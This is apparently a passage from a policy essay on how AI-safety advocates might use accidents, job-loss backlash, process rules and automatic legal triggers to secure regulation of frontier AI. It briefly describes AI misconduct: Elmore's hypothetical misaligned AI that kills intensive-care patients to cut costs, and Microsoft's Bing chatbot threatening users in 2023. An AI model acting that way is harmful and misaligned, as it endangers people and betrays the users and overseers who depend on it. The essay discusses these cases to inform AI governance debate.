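### The reply from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or even allowing them in the morally important sense. They think someone "allows" an accident mainly when others would ordinarily expect that person to help and the person knew how to prevent it. They propose putting more effort into turning an accident into good policy after it happens.

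The correction is fair, but a legislator who votes against licensing because liability would let more accidents happen comes close to allowing accidents by their own definition. Accident leveraging is much easier to defend as preparation, with drafts and alliances ready in case prevention fails, than as a reason to prevent fewer accidents.

They make three objections to relying on anger over jobs. First, they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and say it has usually caused only temporary delays. They mention New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol as a partial exception, though station owners sought that law to protect their prices. Second, unrest in one country has little effect on policy in another. If European workers won a ban, the United States and China could keep automating and grow faster, which would tempt Europe to lift it. Third,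 the more widely people use AI, the harder it becomes to withdraw.

The objection about delay is weaker than it seems, because Sterri and Skjelbred count a temporary moratorium as a ban if it gives researchers time to work on safety. A ten-year delay might be very valuable to someone who thinks researchers could solve misalignment in that time.

The objection about borders applies to accidents too. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, while France kept its reactors and went on building more. An accident at an American AI company might likewise persuade Americans but not the Chinese.

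Wide adoption is the most serious problem for Sterri and Skjelbred, because their plan depends on it. A bank that has replaced its call centre can't quickly rehire the staff, and its remaining employees may need the software to do their jobs. Faster automation may make displaced workers angrier, but it will also make everyone else depend more on AI. Cappelen and colleagues say they are unsure how to weigh these two effects, and that finding a way to test the idea will be the hard part. Golin and Rauh have made a start with a survey experiment in which frightened workers asked for taxes and benefits.

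### What would an accident have to look like?

In August 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed criteria for judging in advance whether a disaster would work as a warning shot. The disaster would have to be likely, sudden, and early enough for governments to respond. It would also have to be visceral, meaning that people feel its effects or are shocked by them, and unexpected enough to change their minds. People would have to attribute it to AI, and it would have to create a backlash against AI development instead of a demand for more of it. Finally, there would have to be a workable policy response and advocates in a position to press for it.

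Birkland and Kingdon would recognise most of these conditions. The condition about backlash is the most useful addition, because a disaster can get people's attention and still leave them wanting more AI. The table gives the proposal's assessments in words. It omits the condition about an available response, which the proposal did not grade. The last row applies the same conditions to mass job loss, which the proposal left for later.

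| Event | Likely and timely? | Visceral, sudden and unexpected? | Attributed to AI? | Backlash against AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Plausible, but perhaps too late to act | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Weak, because it is gradual and partly secret | Not a main concern | Unlikely |
| Armed robots in war or policing | Partly happening already | Visceral, but gradual | People may blame the makers or the police | Doubtful |
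| Much better drone software | Plausible, and perhaps early | Only if it easily beats older drones | Not a main concern | Doubtful |
| AI cyberattack on vital services | Plausible | Visceral, but gradual and widely expected | Fairly easily | More likely a demand for AI defences |
| Mass job loss | Uncertain, and perhaps after the danger | Visceral for those affected, but usually gradual and widely forecast | Disputed | Yes, though mostly against the use of AI |

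A pandemic would shock people, but scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI helped create a virus would be harder still. The attacker could split the work among several accounts and models. The company behind a model might have deleted the conversations or might prefer to hide them. A pandemic would also make people want AI that could design vaccines faster.

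Military officers who use AI to find targets see a large benefit and few obvious drawbacks, so they have little reason to want less of it. Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd in a rich democracy might cause more alarm, but people could direct much of their anger at the police.

Two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents show what makes an impression. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. By this standard the attack on Hugging Face was a poor warning shot, because it had a clear cause but did not disrupt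 anyone's daily life.

The proposal concludes that governments shouldn't wait for a warning shot, because there may well be none that leads to an adequate response. This depends on what counts as adequate. The proposal calls for a complete halt, which would require a very strong backlash. A rule requiring outside tests before a company uses a new model internally would need much less, and several smaller incidents might be enough to get it passed.

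AI companies can offer more AI as the remedy after a pandemic or a cyberattack, and this is the biggest weakness of most of the other events. Mass job loss does best on this point, because that remedy is hard to sell to people whom AI has just replaced. But employers can dispute the cause, the losses may build up slowly, and forecasters have predicted them so often that they may not change many minds. Also, none of the job bills already drafted would stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

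### Will people understand what happened?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks advocates of AI safety put too much faith in disasters. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

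In her view, a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. She says her own warning shot was ChatGPT. Millions of people simply used it for tasks like writing emails, but she had studied the arguments about language and machines, so seeing a computer hold a conversation persuaded her to leave her job and campaign for a pause.

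The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, goes further and argues that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet in a near miss, one person may conclude that the danger is real and another that the safeguards worked. Early signs of danger may also look silly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and people made jokes and songs about it because it couldn't carry out the threats.

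Even people who agree that AI caused a disaster may draw the wrong lesson from it. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to stop it, so any warning would come from a weaker AI. If a terrorist used one to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they had to hurry to build a better defence. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, adds that political groups now get such different news that many people may not hear the warning.

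These arguments show why a disaster might fail to persuade the public, but laws can pass without an educated public. The Elixir deaths changed the drug law because officials understood what had gone wrong, and Birkland's earthquake engineers won laws without a mass movement. Elmore is probably right that someone has to prepare, but preparing a few hundred officials, committee staff and reporters might achieve more than trying to educate everyone. But the drug makers of the 1930s were less powerful than today's AI companies, so public pressure may matter more this time.

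Developers could fully understand a disaster and still keep racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why with a model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. In a simplified version, the first developer to build a very powerful AI wins a prize worth *V*, and the second wins nothing. Whoever comes first, a disaster happens with probability *p*, and each developer then loses *D*.

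- Coming first is worth *V* − *pD*.
- Coming second is worth −*pD*.
- The advantage of coming first is the difference between them, which is *V*.

The cost of the disaster, *D*, cancels out, so even a warning shot that convinced both developers that *D* is ten times larger than they had thought would give neither less reason to race. If a developer believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, a warning shot gives it more reason to race. Suppose the developer puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent if it wins and 10 per cent if its rival wins, and the prize is worth $100 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, coming first is worth $150 billion more than coming second. If a warning shot raises the estimated cost to $4 trillion, the advantage rises to $300 billion.

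The result assumes that a rival will build the AI if the first developer stops, as many developers say they believe, and that the law stays the same. The paper concludes that a warning shot would help only if it were severe enough for governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for the harm. So on this model, people who fear catastrophe can't rely on an accident to frighten companies into slowing down.

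### Should governments wait for more evidence?

Relying on an accident or on mass unemployment means waiting for the harm. So does asking for strong evidence before regulating AI, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting this standard too high makes the evidence harder to get.

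They give several reasons why the existing evidence is likely to understate the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A technology can also work well until it suddenly fails, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did after nine successful flights. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research in order to delay rules.

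Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as where they can deploy a model. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. A lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence.

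They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, records of computing power, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, so that a company couldn't treat the paperwork as a formality.

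The people they criticise also have a serious point. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. Rules based on guesses can also miss their target, as California's reporting rule may have done with the Hugging Face attack.

In practice the two sides agree more than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues attack it at length, partly because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. But their list includes all the main recommendations of Bommasani's later report for Newsom, and SB 53, which followed the report, consists mostly of process rules.

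However, a duty to report doesn't guarantee useful information, as New York found with its rule on AI layoffs. Process rules for AI developers could fail the same way unless someone outside the company can check what it reports. That makes outside assessments more valuable than most of the other measures listed, and probably harder to pass.

### Choosing allies

People who fear catastrophe also have to decide whom to work with before any crisis comes. Leicht describes three choices in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*.

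Those who fear catastrophe could ally with groups that AI threatens, such as unions and professions that expect to lose work. This would bring voters and organisations that safety campaigners lack, and campaigners and workers might both support slowing AI down. But officials who favour technology would then see the campaigners as opponents of progress, which would make it harder to present safety rules to them.

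Those who fear catastrophe could instead ally with technology leaders who expect enormous benefits from AI. Many safety advocates share that hope and disagree mainly about how easily things could go wrong. But if voters turn against the industry, they may turn against its allies too.

Or they could stay out of the conflict and offer technical proposals to both parties. That avoids making enemies, but perhaps no politician will care enough to fight for the proposals. An expensive or restrictive rule is unlikely to pass quietly on expert advice alone. If even one safety group takes sides, the other party may stop believing that the rest are neutral.

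The campaign for SB 1047 is a small test of the alliance with workers. Film and television actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI copies of them without consent or payment. The following year, safety advocates sought the support of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which then urged Newsom to sign the bill. On 17 September 2024 he signed two other bills the union wanted, restricting the use of digital copies of performers, but twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047.

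The actors therefore got protection for their work, while the safety advocates got an ally but no law. The alliance may still have helped, since the legislature passed the bill and Newsom was also under pressure from AI companies and members of Congress who opposed it. But the outcome shows that a governor can satisfy a union without giving its allies anything. Safety advocates who join a campaign about jobs would do better to have both subjects in the same bill, so that a politician couldn't accept one and reject the other.

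Allying with only one party is also risky while Democrats control Congress and a Republican president can veto its bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is one way round this problem, because it has backers in both parties and covers both labour markets and runaway models.

### Rules that switch on by themselves

Andrew Hall, a political economist who writes the newsletter Free Systems, proposes preparing for anger over jobs before it starts. In May 2026, he thought Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet turned against it. He predicted that a real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI.

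Hall calls the number arbitrary but bases it on recent elections, in which the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. The estimate comes from ordinary economic cycles, so it may not hold if AI destroys jobs while the economy grows.

Starting from the 4 per cent unemployment of November 2026, Hall's threshold for a backlash would be 6 per cent. He cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. If they are right, the backlash might barely have begun by then, and Sterri and Skjelbred's plan needs one strong enough to produce an international ban. But the economists disagreed widely about the longer term, so a much larger shock remains possible.

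Hall also doubts that AI companies can settle the matter in advance. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power and a programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Hall expects the public to see such plans as an opening offer from the companies that caused the problem. He wants the companies to concentrate instead on publishing data about how people use AI and which jobs it is affecting. Government statisticians would need to improve their figures too.

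With better data, legislators could write self-activating triggers, rules that take effect only when a measurement crosses a set level. For example, a law could require AI companies to share profits and compensate workers only if unemployment reached a certain rate. Casar's rising tax rates and Wyden's longer benefits already work partly this way. Triggers let people who disagree about the future support the same law, because those who expect no jobs crisis also expect that the payments will never be required.

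Hall fears that politicians in a crisis will use whatever policies are at hand, including moratoria on data centres and heavy taxes on computing power, so he wants experts to develop alternatives now. People who fear catastrophe may disagree with him about these measures, because both could slow the development of dangerous models. Better data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because their aims conflict. Hall wants to protect the benefits of AI from an angry public, while some safety advocates would accept losing many of those benefits in exchange for more time.

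A trigger based on unemployment also does nothing about a dangerous model that hasn't cost anyone a job. Legislators could write a similar trigger for catastrophic risk, based on a different measurement. For example, a law could require government tests before internal deployment once AI was doing a certain share of a developer's research. Companies that think that point is decades away would have little reason to object.

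It would be hard to know when a developer had reached that level. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Developers also hold most of the data and would have a reason to argue that they were below the threshold. Such a trigger would therefore need inspectors with access to the companies from the start, and Congress would have to approve that access before there was any disaster to justify it.
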